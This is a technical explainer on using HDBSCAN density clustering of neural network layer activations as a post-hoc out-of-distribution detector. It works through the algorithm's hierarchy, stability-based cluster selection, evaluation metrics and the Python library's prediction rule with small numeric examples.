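# HDBSCAN clustering as an out-of-distribution detector for neural network features

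## What the detector does and the ideas it rests on

HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves the rest ungrouped. A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers as it computes its output, and each list is a point in a high-dimensional space. An out-of-distribution detector based on HDBSCAN clusters the lists that a network produces on familiar data, then flags a new input if it falls in none of the clusters.

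An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same kind of data as the reference set used to form the clusters, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source or condition. For a network that reads handwritten digits, a new handwritten 7 is ID, while a letter of the alphabet or a photograph is OOD. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines the detection task as deciding whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data.

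### Why a network needs a separate check

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned offsets and passes the results through a simple function $\sigma$:

$$g^{(k)}(x) = \sigma\left(W^{(k)} g^{(k-1)}(x) + b^{(k)}\right), \qquad g^{(0)}(x) = x$$

The numbers in $g^{(k)}(x)$ are the activations of layer $k$ for the input $x$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The feature vector of an input is the list of numbers that a detector computes from one layer's activations. The detector can use a simple layer's activations directly, but convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, output grids of numbers that the designer usually has to summarise first.

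A classifier's last layer gives one score $f_k$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

Softmax exponentiates the class scores, so a modest lead can produce a probability close to 1. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives the top class a probability of 0.88, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. The formula doesn't measure whether the input resembles the training data, and the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input is. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, its top probability averaged 91%.

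*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network can become more confident as inputs move further from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region its scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. For almost any input $x$, the scaled input $\alpha x$ stays in a single region once $\alpha$ is large enough. As $\alpha$ grows further, the gap between the leading class and the others widens linearly, and the leading probability tends to 1. The theorem requires only the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part in a region, and inputs that can grow without bound. It therefore does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are limited to a range such as 0 to 1.

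The same argument gives a reason to look at hidden activations. Class scores are a fixed linear function of the last hidden layer's activations, plus an offset, so they can grow without limit only if the activations do. Such an extreme input therefore has both a class probability near 1 and a feature vector far from anything in the training data.

Softmax probabilities can still help with detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that OOD inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than correctly classified ID inputs, even where both are high. For the digit classifier, a genuine digit got a higher top probability than a noise image in about 90% of random pairs. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, newspaper words scored higher than weblog words in only 61% of pairs, but weblogs are close to newspaper text in style. Any detector that works on features should outperform this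 baseline, which takes little computation.

Another approach is to change the network. Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their probabilities evenly on noise images, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence. The HDBSCAN detector is instead a post-hoc method, which Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues define in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) as one that attaches a scoring rule to a trained model without retraining it or changing its architecture.

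### Density clustering and the trouble with one radius

HDBSCAN descends from DBSCAN, which *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* (Ester, Kriegel and colleagues, 1996) introduced for data such as satellite measurements. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point is a core point if at least that many points, itself included, lie within the radius. Core points within that radius of each other belong to the same cluster, so a cluster spreads from neighbour to neighbour and can take any shape. Any other point joins a cluster if it lies within the radius of a core point, and is labelled noise if it does not. Unlike k-means, DBSCAN does not need the number of clusters in advance or force stray points into the nearest cluster.

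The radius is the same everywhere, and that causes difficulties when groups differ in density. Consider fifteen points on a line, with a neighbour count of 3:

- a tight group at 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4
- a second tight group at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4
- a loose group at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18

The loose group becomes a cluster only if the radius is at least 2. But any radius of 0.6 or more merges the two tight groups, since the gap between them runs from 0.4 to 1.0, so no single radius recovers all three groups.

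With a small radius, DBSCAN labels the loose group as noise, so the detector would flag new inputs of that ordinary kind as out-of-distribution. A large radius would make it accept a new point at 0.7 as familiar, although no reference point lies there. Ester and colleagues knew of the merging problem and suggested running DBSCAN again inside the clusters it had found.

*Density-Based Clustering Based on Hierarchical Density Estimates* (Campello, Moulavi and Sander, 2013) introduced HDBSCAN, which does not require the user to choose a radius. The algorithm builds a hierarchy of clusters across all radii and selects the most stable ones, which may come from different density levels. In the example, it could keep the two tight groups apart at a small radius and still keep the loose group at a larger one.

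### The detector in four steps

1. Run the trained network on a reference set of ID inputs and make a feature vector for each from one layer's activations.
2. Cluster these feature vectors with HDBSCAN.
3. Run the network on a new input, make its feature vector in the same way, and find its place among the existing clusters, which stay fixed.
4. Flag the input as OOD if it belongs to no cluster. Otherwise accept it.

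The procedure uses no class labels or softmax probabilities, so it also suits networks that output something other than a class. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, on a neural radio receiver, in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, though they examined the receiver mainly to see what its layers had learned.

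The HDBSCAN detector is closely related to bounding-box abstraction, the method that Yahiaoui and colleagues extend. Bounding-box abstraction splits the feature vectors of each class into groups with k-means and draws a box around each group, using the smallest and largest value in every coordinate. It flags a new input whose features lie outside all the boxes of its predicted class. Each box must contain every training point in its group, so one stray point can enlarge it, whereas HDBSCAN can leave that point out of its clusters.

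This use of clustering assumes that ID feature vectors form dense regions and that OOD feature vectors fall outside them. If the first assumption fails, much of the ID data belongs to no cluster and the detector raises false alarms. If the second fails, OOD inputs land inside clusters and the detector misses them.

### An outlier in the reference set is a different thing

Noise points and OOD inputs are different. Ester and colleagues define noise as the points in a database that belong to none of its clusters. The detector clusters a reference set of ID inputs, so its noise points are also ID inputs. A noise point may be a rare but legitimate case, such as a digit in unusual handwriting. An OOD input comes from outside the reference set and arrives after the clustering is finished.

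Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the same distinction between outlier detection and OOD detection, because an outlier may come from a low-density part of the training distribution without any shift in the data. The detector labels both cases "no cluster", so it cannot tell a rare ID input from an OOD one. It can also make the opposite error. If the reference set contains many recordings from a faulty sensor, they may form a dense cluster of their own, and the detector will then accept later recordings with the same fault.

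A clustering algorithm assigns only the points it is given, so step 3 needs a separate rule for points that come later.

### Counting the errors

Two rates measure the detector's mistakes. The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs it flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs it accepts. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these rates, because a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right when OOD inputs are rare.

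Many detectors give each input a graded score, and the user flags every input above some threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. The table below shows made-up scores for 20 ID and 20 OOD inputs, where a higher score means the input is less familiar.

| Score | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
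| 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 12 |

Suppose the user flags every input that scores above 5, and this flags 1 of 20 ID inputs and misses 4 of 20 OOD inputs. The false alarm rate is then 5%, and the miss rate is 20%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as one half (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, the OOD input has the higher score in 386 of the 400 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.965.

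HDBSCAN's plain answer, in a cluster or in none, has only two values. Ties are then common, and the area reduces to

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{\text{false alarm rate} + \text{miss rate}}{2}$$

If the detector in the table reported only whether a score exceeded 5, its AUROC would drop from 0.965 to 0.875, although its decisions at that threshold would be the same. A comparison between a yes-or-no detector and a graded one has to allow for this.

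The other common figure is the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), which is used in two opposite senses. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), the positives are ID inputs, so FPR95 is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, which is 20% in the table. In *What Information Matters?* (2026), the positives are OOD inputs, so FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of them. In the table, that threshold flags every score of 4 or more and gives a rate of 10%. Lower is better in both senses, but a value in one sense can't be compared with a value in the other.

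These rates don't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of alarms that are correct depends on it heavily. If 10 out of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with the 5% false alarm rate and 20% miss rate from above catches 8 of the 10 and raises about 500 false alarms.

### How safe the two assumptions are

Networks trained with class labels give the density assumption some support. In Fraunhofer's *Is it all a cluster game?*, networks trained with labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, formed much better separated class clusters than a network trained without labels. The network trained without labels still gave competitive detection when the researchers measured distance from one global cluster. A single dense mass can therefore satisfy the assumption, provided that foreign inputs fall outside it. Tuononen and colleagues found roughly a single mass in the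 radio receiver.

The separation assumption is the more doubtful of the two. Training gives a network features that help with its own task, and these need not be the features that would set a foreign input apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and a standard detector that measures distance to each class in feature space reached an AUROC of 0.537. A density-based method would have the same problem, because the dogs that overlap with the cats lie in a dense region.

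Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features from ImageNet networks to find out how much of the failure comes from the features. Even with labels, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, which is somewhat too strong, since a linear classifier can miss a curved boundary that a clustering algorithm might follow.

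In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) also tried a non-linear classifier. Their networks predict properties of materials, such as refractive index, and their OOD sets are materials with a different composition or crystal structure. Across 264 settings, the linear classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.543, the non-linear one 0.542, and the best of 15 post-hoc detectors 0.531. HDBSCAN was not among the 15, but several of them rely on nearest neighbours or density estimates. In a few settings the trained classifiers reached an AUROC close to 1, so the features there held a usable signal. In more than four fifths of the settings, the linear classifier scored no higher than 0.55, so those features held little signal for a detector to use.

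These results are poor partly because of how Yu and colleagues define OOD. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's predictions were no worse on the OOD materials than on the ID ones. Where predictions did get worse, detectors based on distance or density tended to do better as the gap in error widened. The separation assumption therefore seems more plausible for changes that disrupt the network's computation than for changes the network doesn't need to represent to do its task.

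Even when the features contain the difference, it may occupy only a few dimensions. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of the same distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the directions that best revealed a given OOD set. But the directions that suited one OOD set made detection worse on others, and choosing them requires OOD examples. HDBSCAN has the same weakness because its distances use every coordinate of the feature vector, relevant or not.

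## How HDBSCAN builds its hierarchy and chooses clusters

HDBSCAN takes a set of points and a distance measure, and labels each point with a cluster number, or with -1 if it leaves the point unclustered. It adjusts the distances for local density and links the points into a tree. It then cuts the tree's edges from longest to shortest, discards small fragments, and selects the clusters that last longest.

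The whole procedure can be followed by hand with nine points on a line: 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 25. They form two groups of four, with 25 on its own. The minimum cluster size, the fewest points that can count as a cluster, is 3.

### Distances that allow for density

The user chooses a neighbour count $k$. The core distance $\kappa(x)$ of a point $x$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. It is small where data are dense, so $1/\kappa(x)$ is a rough estimate of the density around $x$. In the example, the core distance is the distance to the nearest other point, which is 1 for each of the eight grouped points and 12 for the point 25.

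Campello and colleagues count a point as its own first neighbour, so the example has $k = 2$ in their terms. McInnes, Astels and Healy describe the parameter in their Python library for the algorithm the same way, but the code (*Source code for hdbscan.hdbscan_*) looks up one more neighbour than the user asks for, so the same example needs a value of 1 there. A value of $k$ copied into the library from a paper that uses Campello and colleagues' convention would therefore be one too high.

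The mutual reachability distance between two different points is the largest of three numbers:

$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a, b) = \max\{\kappa(a),\ \kappa(b),\ d(a, b)\}$$

The mutual reachability distance between two points is the smallest radius at which both are core points and lie within that radius of each other (Ghosh, Naldi and colleagues, 2024, *Unsupervised Parameter-free Outlier Detection using HDBSCAN\* Outlier Profiles*).

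In the nine-point example this formula changes nothing, because the distance between two points is never less than either one's distance to its nearest neighbour. A larger $k$ matters when there are stray points. Suppose a tenth point lies at 6.5, halfway between the groups. With ordinary distances, it splits the gap of 7 into two steps of 3.5, and the groups join much sooner. If the core distance is instead the distance to the third nearest other point, the stray point has a core distance of 4.5, and both steps lengthen to 4.5. The groups then join later than with ordinary distances, but still sooner than without the stray point. Single-linkage clustering, an older method that repeatedly joins the two closest groups, does not make this adjustment, so a few stray points can chain separate clusters together.

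### From a spanning tree to a hierarchy

We can connect every pair of points with an edge whose length is their mutual reachability distance, then remove every edge longer than a chosen radius $\varepsilon$. The core points that remain connected form the clusters at that radius, and the other points are noise.

Campello and colleagues show that these are exactly the clusters of DBSCAN\*, their stricter version of DBSCAN. DBSCAN\* labels border points as noise because their estimated density is below the threshold, whereas DBSCAN would add them to a nearby core point's cluster. As the radius shrinks from infinity to zero, the DBSCAN\* clusters nest inside one another and form a hierarchy. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, point out that a user can get the DBSCAN clustering for any radius from a single HDBSCAN run.

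Nine points have 36 edges between them, but HDBSCAN needs only the eight in a minimum spanning tree, which is a set of edges that connects all the points with the smallest possible total length. If a chain of edges, each no longer than $\varepsilon$, connects two points, then the path between them in the tree has no edge longer than $\varepsilon$ either. If it did, replacing that edge with one from the chain would make the tree shorter. Removing every edge longer than $\varepsilon$ from the tree therefore leaves the same groups as removing every such edge from the full set.

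In the example, the spanning tree has three edges of length 1 inside each group, an edge of length 7 from 3 to 10, and an edge of length 12 from 13 to 25. HDBSCAN removes them from longest to shortest, which has the same effect as shrinking the radius, as *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) also notes. It removes edges of equal length together. The density level of each removal is $\lambda = 1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the length of the edge, so $\lambda$ rises as the edges get shorter.

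| Edge length removed | Density level λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 25 separates from the other eight points |
| 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | The eight points split into 0–3 and 10–13 |
| 1 | 1 | Both groups break up into single points |

### The condensed tree

With thousands of points, most cuts only detach one or two from the edge of a large group. A hierarchy that treated each of these as a split would be too large to use. HDBSCAN therefore compares the pieces left by each cut with the minimum cluster size:

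- If two or more pieces are large enough, the cluster splits, and each of those pieces becomes a new cluster.
- If only one piece is large enough, it continues as the same cluster, and the remaining points fall out.
- If no piece is large enough, the cluster ends.

The result is the condensed tree, which also records the level at which each point left each cluster it belonged to. The later steps need these levels.

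In the example, the root is the cluster of all nine points. The point 25 falls out of it at λ = 1/12, since one point is fewer than the three needed to form a cluster. The root then splits at λ = 1/7 into two clusters of four points, which both end at λ = 1. The condensed tree has three clusters, the root and these two groups.

A point can fall out even if it lies in a very dense spot. If there were another point at 25.1, it and the point at 25 would be ten times closer together than any two points in the groups. But a pair is still below the minimum cluster size, so both would fall out at λ = 1/12. A few nearly identical recordings of a rare condition are therefore not enough for a detector to treat that condition as familiar.

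### Stability

HDBSCAN then chooses among the nested clusters. It gives higher scores to clusters that keep many points over a wide range of density levels.

The measure comes from a statistical view of clustering. Suppose the data come from an unknown density $f$, and picture $f$ as a landscape partly under water. At water level $\lambda$, the separate islands are the clusters. As the water rises, an island shrinks, splits or disappears. The excess of mass of an island $C$ is the volume of land above the level $\lambda_{\min}(C)$ at which it first became separate:

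$$E(C) = \int_{C} \left(f(x) - \lambda_{\min}(C)\right) dx$$

This quantity can't settle a choice between a cluster and its own parts, because the volume of a large island includes all the peaks that later become islands of their own. Campello and colleagues therefore stop counting at the level where the cluster splits. For a finite set of points, the integral becomes a sum, which they call the stability of the cluster:

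$$S(C) = \sum_{x \in C} \left(\lambda_{\max}(x, C) - \lambda_{\min}(C)\right)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}(x, C)$ is the level at which the point $x$ leaves the cluster $C$, either because $x$ falls out alone or because $C$ splits or ends. The sum covers every point that belonged to $C$ when it appeared.

Each group of four in the example appears at λ = 1/7 and keeps all its points until λ = 1, so its stability is

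$$4 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{7}\right) = \tfrac{24}{7} \approx 3.43$$

The root exists from λ = 0. It loses one point at 1/12 and the other eight at 1/7, so its stability is 1/12 + 8/7, or about 1.23.

Stability has units of one over distance. Stretching the line by a factor of ten would divide every stability by ten and leave the choice of clusters unchanged. A value of 3.43 is therefore meaningful only relative to other values from the same data, and stabilities from two layers of a network are not comparable. McInnes and Healy also call stability the persistence score. The Python library uses "persistence" for a different score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that a cluster lasts over all distance scales.

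In *Hierarchical density estimates for data clustering, visualization, and outlier detection*, Campello, Moulavi and colleagues (2015) extended HDBSCAN into a framework that also covers outlier detection and visualization.

### Excess-of-mass selection and leaf selection

The standard method, excess-of-mass selection, chooses the set of non-overlapping clusters with the greatest total stability. Let $\delta_i$ be 1 if cluster $C_i$ is in the chosen set and 0 if it is not. HDBSCAN maximizes

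$$\sum_{i} \delta_i\, S(C_i)$$

subject to one constraint. A leaf is a cluster that never splits again, and every path from a leaf up towards the root must contain exactly one chosen cluster.

There is no need to try every combination. The algorithm starts at the leaves and works upwards, carrying along the best total $\hat{S}$ found so far in each branch:

$$\hat{S}(C) = \max\left\{S(C),\ \sum_{\text{children } D \text{ of } C} \hat{S}(D)\right\}$$

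If a cluster's stability is at least as large as the highest total stability among selections below it, the algorithm selects the cluster in place of everything beneath it. Otherwise it discards the cluster and keeps the selection below. In the nine-point example, the two groups are leaves directly under the root, so HDBSCAN needs no comparison and selects both, for a total stability of about 6.86. It gives the point 25 the label -1.

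Leaf selection ignores stability and takes every leaf of the condensed tree. McInnes and colleagues offer it as an option that gives the most fine-grained and homogeneous clusters. Campello and colleagues had dismissed the same idea as ad hoc when it was used in an earlier method. Leaf selection and stability-based selection choose the same clusters on the nine points, but they can disagree when one cluster lies inside another.

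To see this, keep 0, 1, 2, 3 and 25, and replace the second group with 10, 11, 12, 13.5, 14.5, 15.5 and 17.5. The new group consists of two trios separated by a gap of 1.5, with a straggler at 17.5. Cutting the edges from longest to shortest now gives these steps:

1. The edge of length 7.5 goes, and 25 falls out of the root.
2. The edge of length 7 goes, and the root splits into cluster A on the left and cluster B on the right.
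3. The edge of length 2 goes, and 17.5 falls out of B at λ = 1/2.
4. The edge of length 1.5 goes, and B splits into its two trios at λ = 2/3.
5. The edges of length 1 go, and all the remaining clusters end.

| Cluster | Members when it appears | Appears at λ | Splits or ends at λ | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/7 | 1 | 3.43 |
| B | 10, 11, 12, 13.5, 14.5, 15.5, 17.5 | 1/7 | 2/3 | 3.50 |
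| Left trio of B | 10, 11, 12 | 2/3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right trio of B | 13.5, 14.5, 15.5 | 2/3 | 1 | 1.00 |

Excess-of-mass selection keeps B because its stability of 3.50 exceeds the trios' total of 2.00. Leaf selection takes A and the two trios. The point at 17.5 belonged to B when B appeared, so excess-of-mass selection includes it in B. It had dropped out of B by the time the trios appeared, so leaf selection leaves it unclustered.

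The excess-of-mass result depends on the width of the gap between the trios. If the gap were between about 1.85 and 2 wide, with all the points to its right shifted accordingly, the trios' total stability would exceed B's. Both methods would then choose the trios and leave the straggler out. If the gap were wider than 2, B would split before the straggler fell out, so both methods would include the straggler in the right-hand cluster.

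The disagreement can be larger in a deeper tree. Campello and colleagues illustrate their method with a tree of ten clusters below the root, six of which are leaves. The best selection has only three clusters, with a total stability of 17.

### Why the root does not count

HDBSCAN leaves the root out of the sum it maximizes, and the Python library returns all the data as one cluster only if the user sets an option to allow it. One reason is that all points are connected at λ = 0, whether they form clear groups or are scattered evenly, so every data set has a root and having one is not evidence of a cluster.

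The root also has an advantage when clusters are compared by stability, because its stability is measured from density zero, while every other cluster's is measured from the density at which it split from its parent. For example, if two groups of four points have a spacing of 1 inside each group and a gap of 1.5 between them, the root would have a stability of 8/1.5, or 5.33, against 2.67 for the two groups together. In this kind of layout, the root would have the higher stability whenever the gap was less than twice the spacing.

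Leaving out the root makes sense when the goal is to find groups in data, but it can harm an OOD detector because familiar inputs may well form one dense mass, as they roughly did in the radio receiver that Tuononen and colleagues studied. If that mass never splits into two large enough pieces, the condensed tree contains only the root. HDBSCAN then selects no clusters and labels every reference point -1, so a detector built on that result would flag every input. This happens to the nine points when the minimum cluster size is 5, because the two groups have only four points each.

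A small split deep inside the mass can be almost as bad. Suppose 980 of 1,000 points fall out one by one before the last 20 split into two clusters of ten. With the root excluded, those two clusters are the only candidates, so 98% of the reference set ends up unclustered.

Allowing the root as a cluster avoids both outcomes. However, every point belongs to the root from λ = 0, including obvious strays such as 25, so a program that selects the root needs a further cutoff to exclude any points.

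### Which reference points end up unclustered

Each reference point starts in the root of the tree and passes into smaller clusters as λ rises, until it falls out. If it has entered a selected cluster by then, HDBSCAN gives it that cluster's label. Otherwise, HDBSCAN leaves it unclustered and labels it -1.

This rule keeps outlying points in clusters more readily than DBSCAN\* does at a single radius. At a radius of 1.8, DBSCAN\* would label 17.5 as noise, because its nearest neighbour is 2 away. HDBSCAN with excess-of-mass selection keeps it in B, though with a lower membership strength than the points deeper inside.

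The rule can also exclude points that once belonged to a sizeable cluster. When the algorithm discards a parent in favour of its children, the points that fell out of the parent before it split are left unclustered. Leaf selection discards every parent, so it leaves at least as many points unclustered as excess-of-mass selection does on the same tree.

The share of points that HDBSCAN leaves unclustered varies widely between data sets. Campello and colleagues tested excess-of-mass selection on nine data sets and two collections of image sets, with the neighbour count and the minimum cluster size both set to 4. HDBSCAN clustered every point in Fisher's iris data, but only 47% of one set of 384 genes and 48% of a set of 945 articles. None of these data came from a neural network, but a detector's reference points are all ID inputs, and if new ID inputs fell outside the clusters as often as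 the genes did, the false alarm rate would be 53%.

A large number of dimensions did not by itself cause poor coverage in these tests. For 253 articles described by 4,636 numbers each, HDBSCAN clustered 94% of them, and the clusters closely matched the known topics, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance agreement). The 945 articles had only 1,431 numbers each, and their index was 0.19. Both tests used cosine distance, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths.

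Researchers disagree about how much the result depends on the neighbour count. Campello and colleagues described methods with such a parameter as quite robust to it in 2013, but Ghosh and colleagues, a group that includes one of the 2013 researchers, warn that even small changes can lead to very different clusters.

### Running cost

For $n$ points with $d$ coordinates each, the original algorithm takes time proportional to $dn^2$, because there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of points and computing each distance requires a pass over all $d$ coordinates. Doubling the number of reference points therefore quadruples the time. Memory is less of a problem, because the algorithm can compute distances as needed and store only the points and the spanning tree. Selecting the clusters adds very little time, since the condensed tree usually has far fewer clusters than there are points.

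McInnes and Healy reduced the computation by avoiding most of the distance calculations. Their version first sorts the points into a space tree, a structure that divides space into nested regions. When it searches for a point's neighbours, it can skip any region further away than the neighbours it has already found. It uses the same shortcut to build the spanning tree in rounds. Each round joins every connected group of points to the nearest point outside it.

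They expect the running time to approach $n \log n$ for many data sets, but give no firm bound because the saving depends on how the data are distributed. In their tests on data with 2 and 50 dimensions, the new version was about 100 times faster than the original authors' Java program at 200,000 points. Some of that difference may come from the implementation rather than the algorithm, since the two programs use different languages.

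Each distance takes time proportional to the dimension $d$ to compute, and space trees avoid fewer of these computations when $d$ is high. A kd-tree, a common type of space tree, halves the data along one coordinate at a time. With 50,000 points, it takes only about ten halvings to reach groups of 40, the library's default size for the smallest regions. If each feature vector has 512 numbers, any one branch of the tree divides the space along at most ten or eleven of them. The regions remain wide in most directions, so the search can rule out few of them.

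For a related type of tree, McInnes and Healy cite a bound that grows only linearly with the number of points but includes the factor $c^{16}$. The expansion constant $c$ limits how many times more points a ball can contain when its radius doubles. For data spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, $c$ is roughly $2^d$, so the bound soon becomes too large to be useful as $d$ grows. Data that lie close to a low-dimensional surface have a smaller $c$, even if each point has many coordinates.

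With Euclidean distance and default settings, the Python library uses the faster spanning-tree algorithm for vectors of up to 60 coordinates and a quadratic one above that, although a comment in the code marks this rule as provisional. Many network layers have more than 60 activations, so the quadratic method applies to their features by default. For 50,000 feature vectors of 512 numbers, it computes about 1.25 billion distances, which takes about 640 billion subtractions.

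## How a new input is placed inside or outside the clusters

hdbscan's *Predicting clusters for new points*, a page in the Python library's documentation, explains why HDBSCAN has no rule of its own for inputs that arrive after the clustering. A new point can change the clustering, because it may complete a new cluster, split an existing one or join two that were separate. If the clusters changed with every query, nobody could compare the label of one input with the label of the next.

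The library's `approximate_predict` function keeps the condensed tree fixed and finds where a new point would fall in it. Its labels are approximate because reclustering all the points, including the new ones, could give different labels. In the documentation's example, the function put 15 of 50 randomly scattered points into clusters and labelled the other 35 as -1. Tuononen and colleagues also placed their test inputs by prediction rather than by reclustering.

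### From neighbours to a label

Let $k$ be the neighbour count used in the clustering. For each new point $x$, the code in hdbscan goes through these steps:

1. Find the $2k$ reference points closest to $x$ in ordinary distance.
2. Take the distance from $x$ to the $(k+1)$-th of them as the core distance of $x$.
3. Compute the mutual reachability distance from $x$ to each of the $2k$ points. Let $p$ be the point with the smallest value and $r$ that value. In a tie, $p$ is the one closest in ordinary distance. The density level of $x$ is $1/r$.
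4. Look up the cluster that $p$ fell out of in the condensed tree. If $p$ fell out at a level no higher than $1/r$, stay there. Otherwise climb from cluster to parent for as long as the current cluster appeared at a level of $1/r$ or higher.
5. If the climb ends in a selected cluster, or in a smaller cluster beneath one, give $x$ that cluster's label. Otherwise give it -1.

The climb is necessary because $p$ may lie deep inside a dense cluster while $x$ lies outside it. In that case $x$ belongs only to the larger, sparser clusters that contain $p$.

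The function also returns a membership strength. For a point in a selected cluster $C$ it is

$$s(x) = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{1/r}{\lambda_{\text{top}}(C)}\right\}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{top}}(C)$ is the highest density level that $C$ reaches before it splits or ends. A point with the label -1 has strength 0.

Prediction takes much less computation than clustering. With 50,000 reference vectors of 512 numbers each, placing a new input requires computing at most 50,000 distances, while clustering required 1.25 billion. The detector must keep every reference vector in memory, which takes about 205 megabytes at the library's precision.

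Take the nine points from before: 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 25, with the core distance as the distance to the nearest other point. The two groups of four split apart when HDBSCAN removed the edge of length 7, and both end at λ = 1. The point 25 is unclustered. Three new inputs then have these results:

| New input | Closest reference point by mutual reachability | Distance $r$ | Level $1/r$ | Result | Strength |
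|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | Accepted | 0.50 |
| 6.5 | 3 and 10, tied | 3.5 | 0.29 | Accepted | 0.29 |
| 21 | 13 | 8 | 0.125 | Rejected | 0 |

The reference point closest to 21 in ordinary distance is 25, which is 4 away. But 25 has a core distance of 12, so its mutual reachability distance from 21 is also 12. By that measure 13 is closer, at a distance of 8. This distance corresponds to a level of 1/8, which is lower than 1/7, the level at which the right-hand group appeared, so the climb passes that group and ends at the root, which HDBSCAN did not select.

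### How the library counts neighbours

The table uses the $k$-th nearest reference point for the core distance of a new input, as the definition of core distance suggests. The library's results differ slightly because its code counts neighbours in three ways:

- During clustering, the core distance of a reference point is the distance to its $k$-th nearest other point.
- For prediction, the code computes these core distances again but counts each point as its own first neighbour, so it uses the $(k-1)$-th nearest other point.
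- For a new input, it uses the $(k+1)$-th nearest reference point.

With $k = 1$, the library uses the distance from 5 to its second nearest reference point, 2. That distance is 3, so the strength of 5 is 1/3 instead of 0.5. The input 6.5 keeps its strength of 0.29 because its two nearest reference points are equally far away, and the library still rejects 21.

The range of accepted inputs also shrinks, from -7 to 20 down to -6 to 19. The right end moves because the stray point at 25 now has a core distance of 0 when recomputed, so it no longer counts as isolated, and the tie between 13 and 25 is broken in favour of 25 for any input beyond 19. A new input attached to an unclustered reference point always gets the label -1, since every cluster above that point in the tree is also unselected. In dense data with a larger $k$, consecutive neighbours lie at similar distances, so the three conventions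 should give similar results.

### Which distances and settings work

Prediction needs a distance measure that the library's space-partitioning trees support. According to the code by McInnes and colleagues, these measures include Euclidean, Manhattan, Chebyshev, Minkowski, Mahalanobis, Canberra, Hamming and Jaccard distance. The library can cluster with cosine distance or a precomputed table of distances, but it then prints a warning and stores no prediction data, so `approximate_predict` stops with an error.

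Instead of using cosine distance, the user can scale every vector to length 1 and use Euclidean distance, which ranks all pairs of points in the same order as cosine distance. But the spacing of the density levels changes, so HDBSCAN may select different clusters.

In the radio receiver study, Tuononen and colleagues used Euclidean distance for their baseline clustering, but their refined method uses Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This distance is not on the library's list. They report assigning the test inputs with "HDBSCAN's predict" but do not explain how it handled this distance. The five steps would work with any distance measure, but someone repeating the experiment would have to program them separately.

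McInnes and colleagues also warn against using `approximate_predict` with the options that merge clusters below a chosen distance or persistence, or that limit the size of clusters, because the function ignores these settings.

### The rule as a distance test

The climb up the tree reduces to one comparison. Suppose that $p$ belongs to a selected cluster $C$, which appeared at level $\lambda_{\min}(C)$. The climb goes past $C$ if that level is at least $1/r$, and it stops at $C$ or below if it is lower. The function therefore accepts $x$ exactly when

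$$r < \varepsilon_{\text{birth}}(C) = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}(C)}$$

apart from exact ties. The birth distance $\varepsilon_{\text{birth}}(C)$ is the length of the edge whose removal split $C$ from the rest of its parent. In the example it is 7 for both groups.

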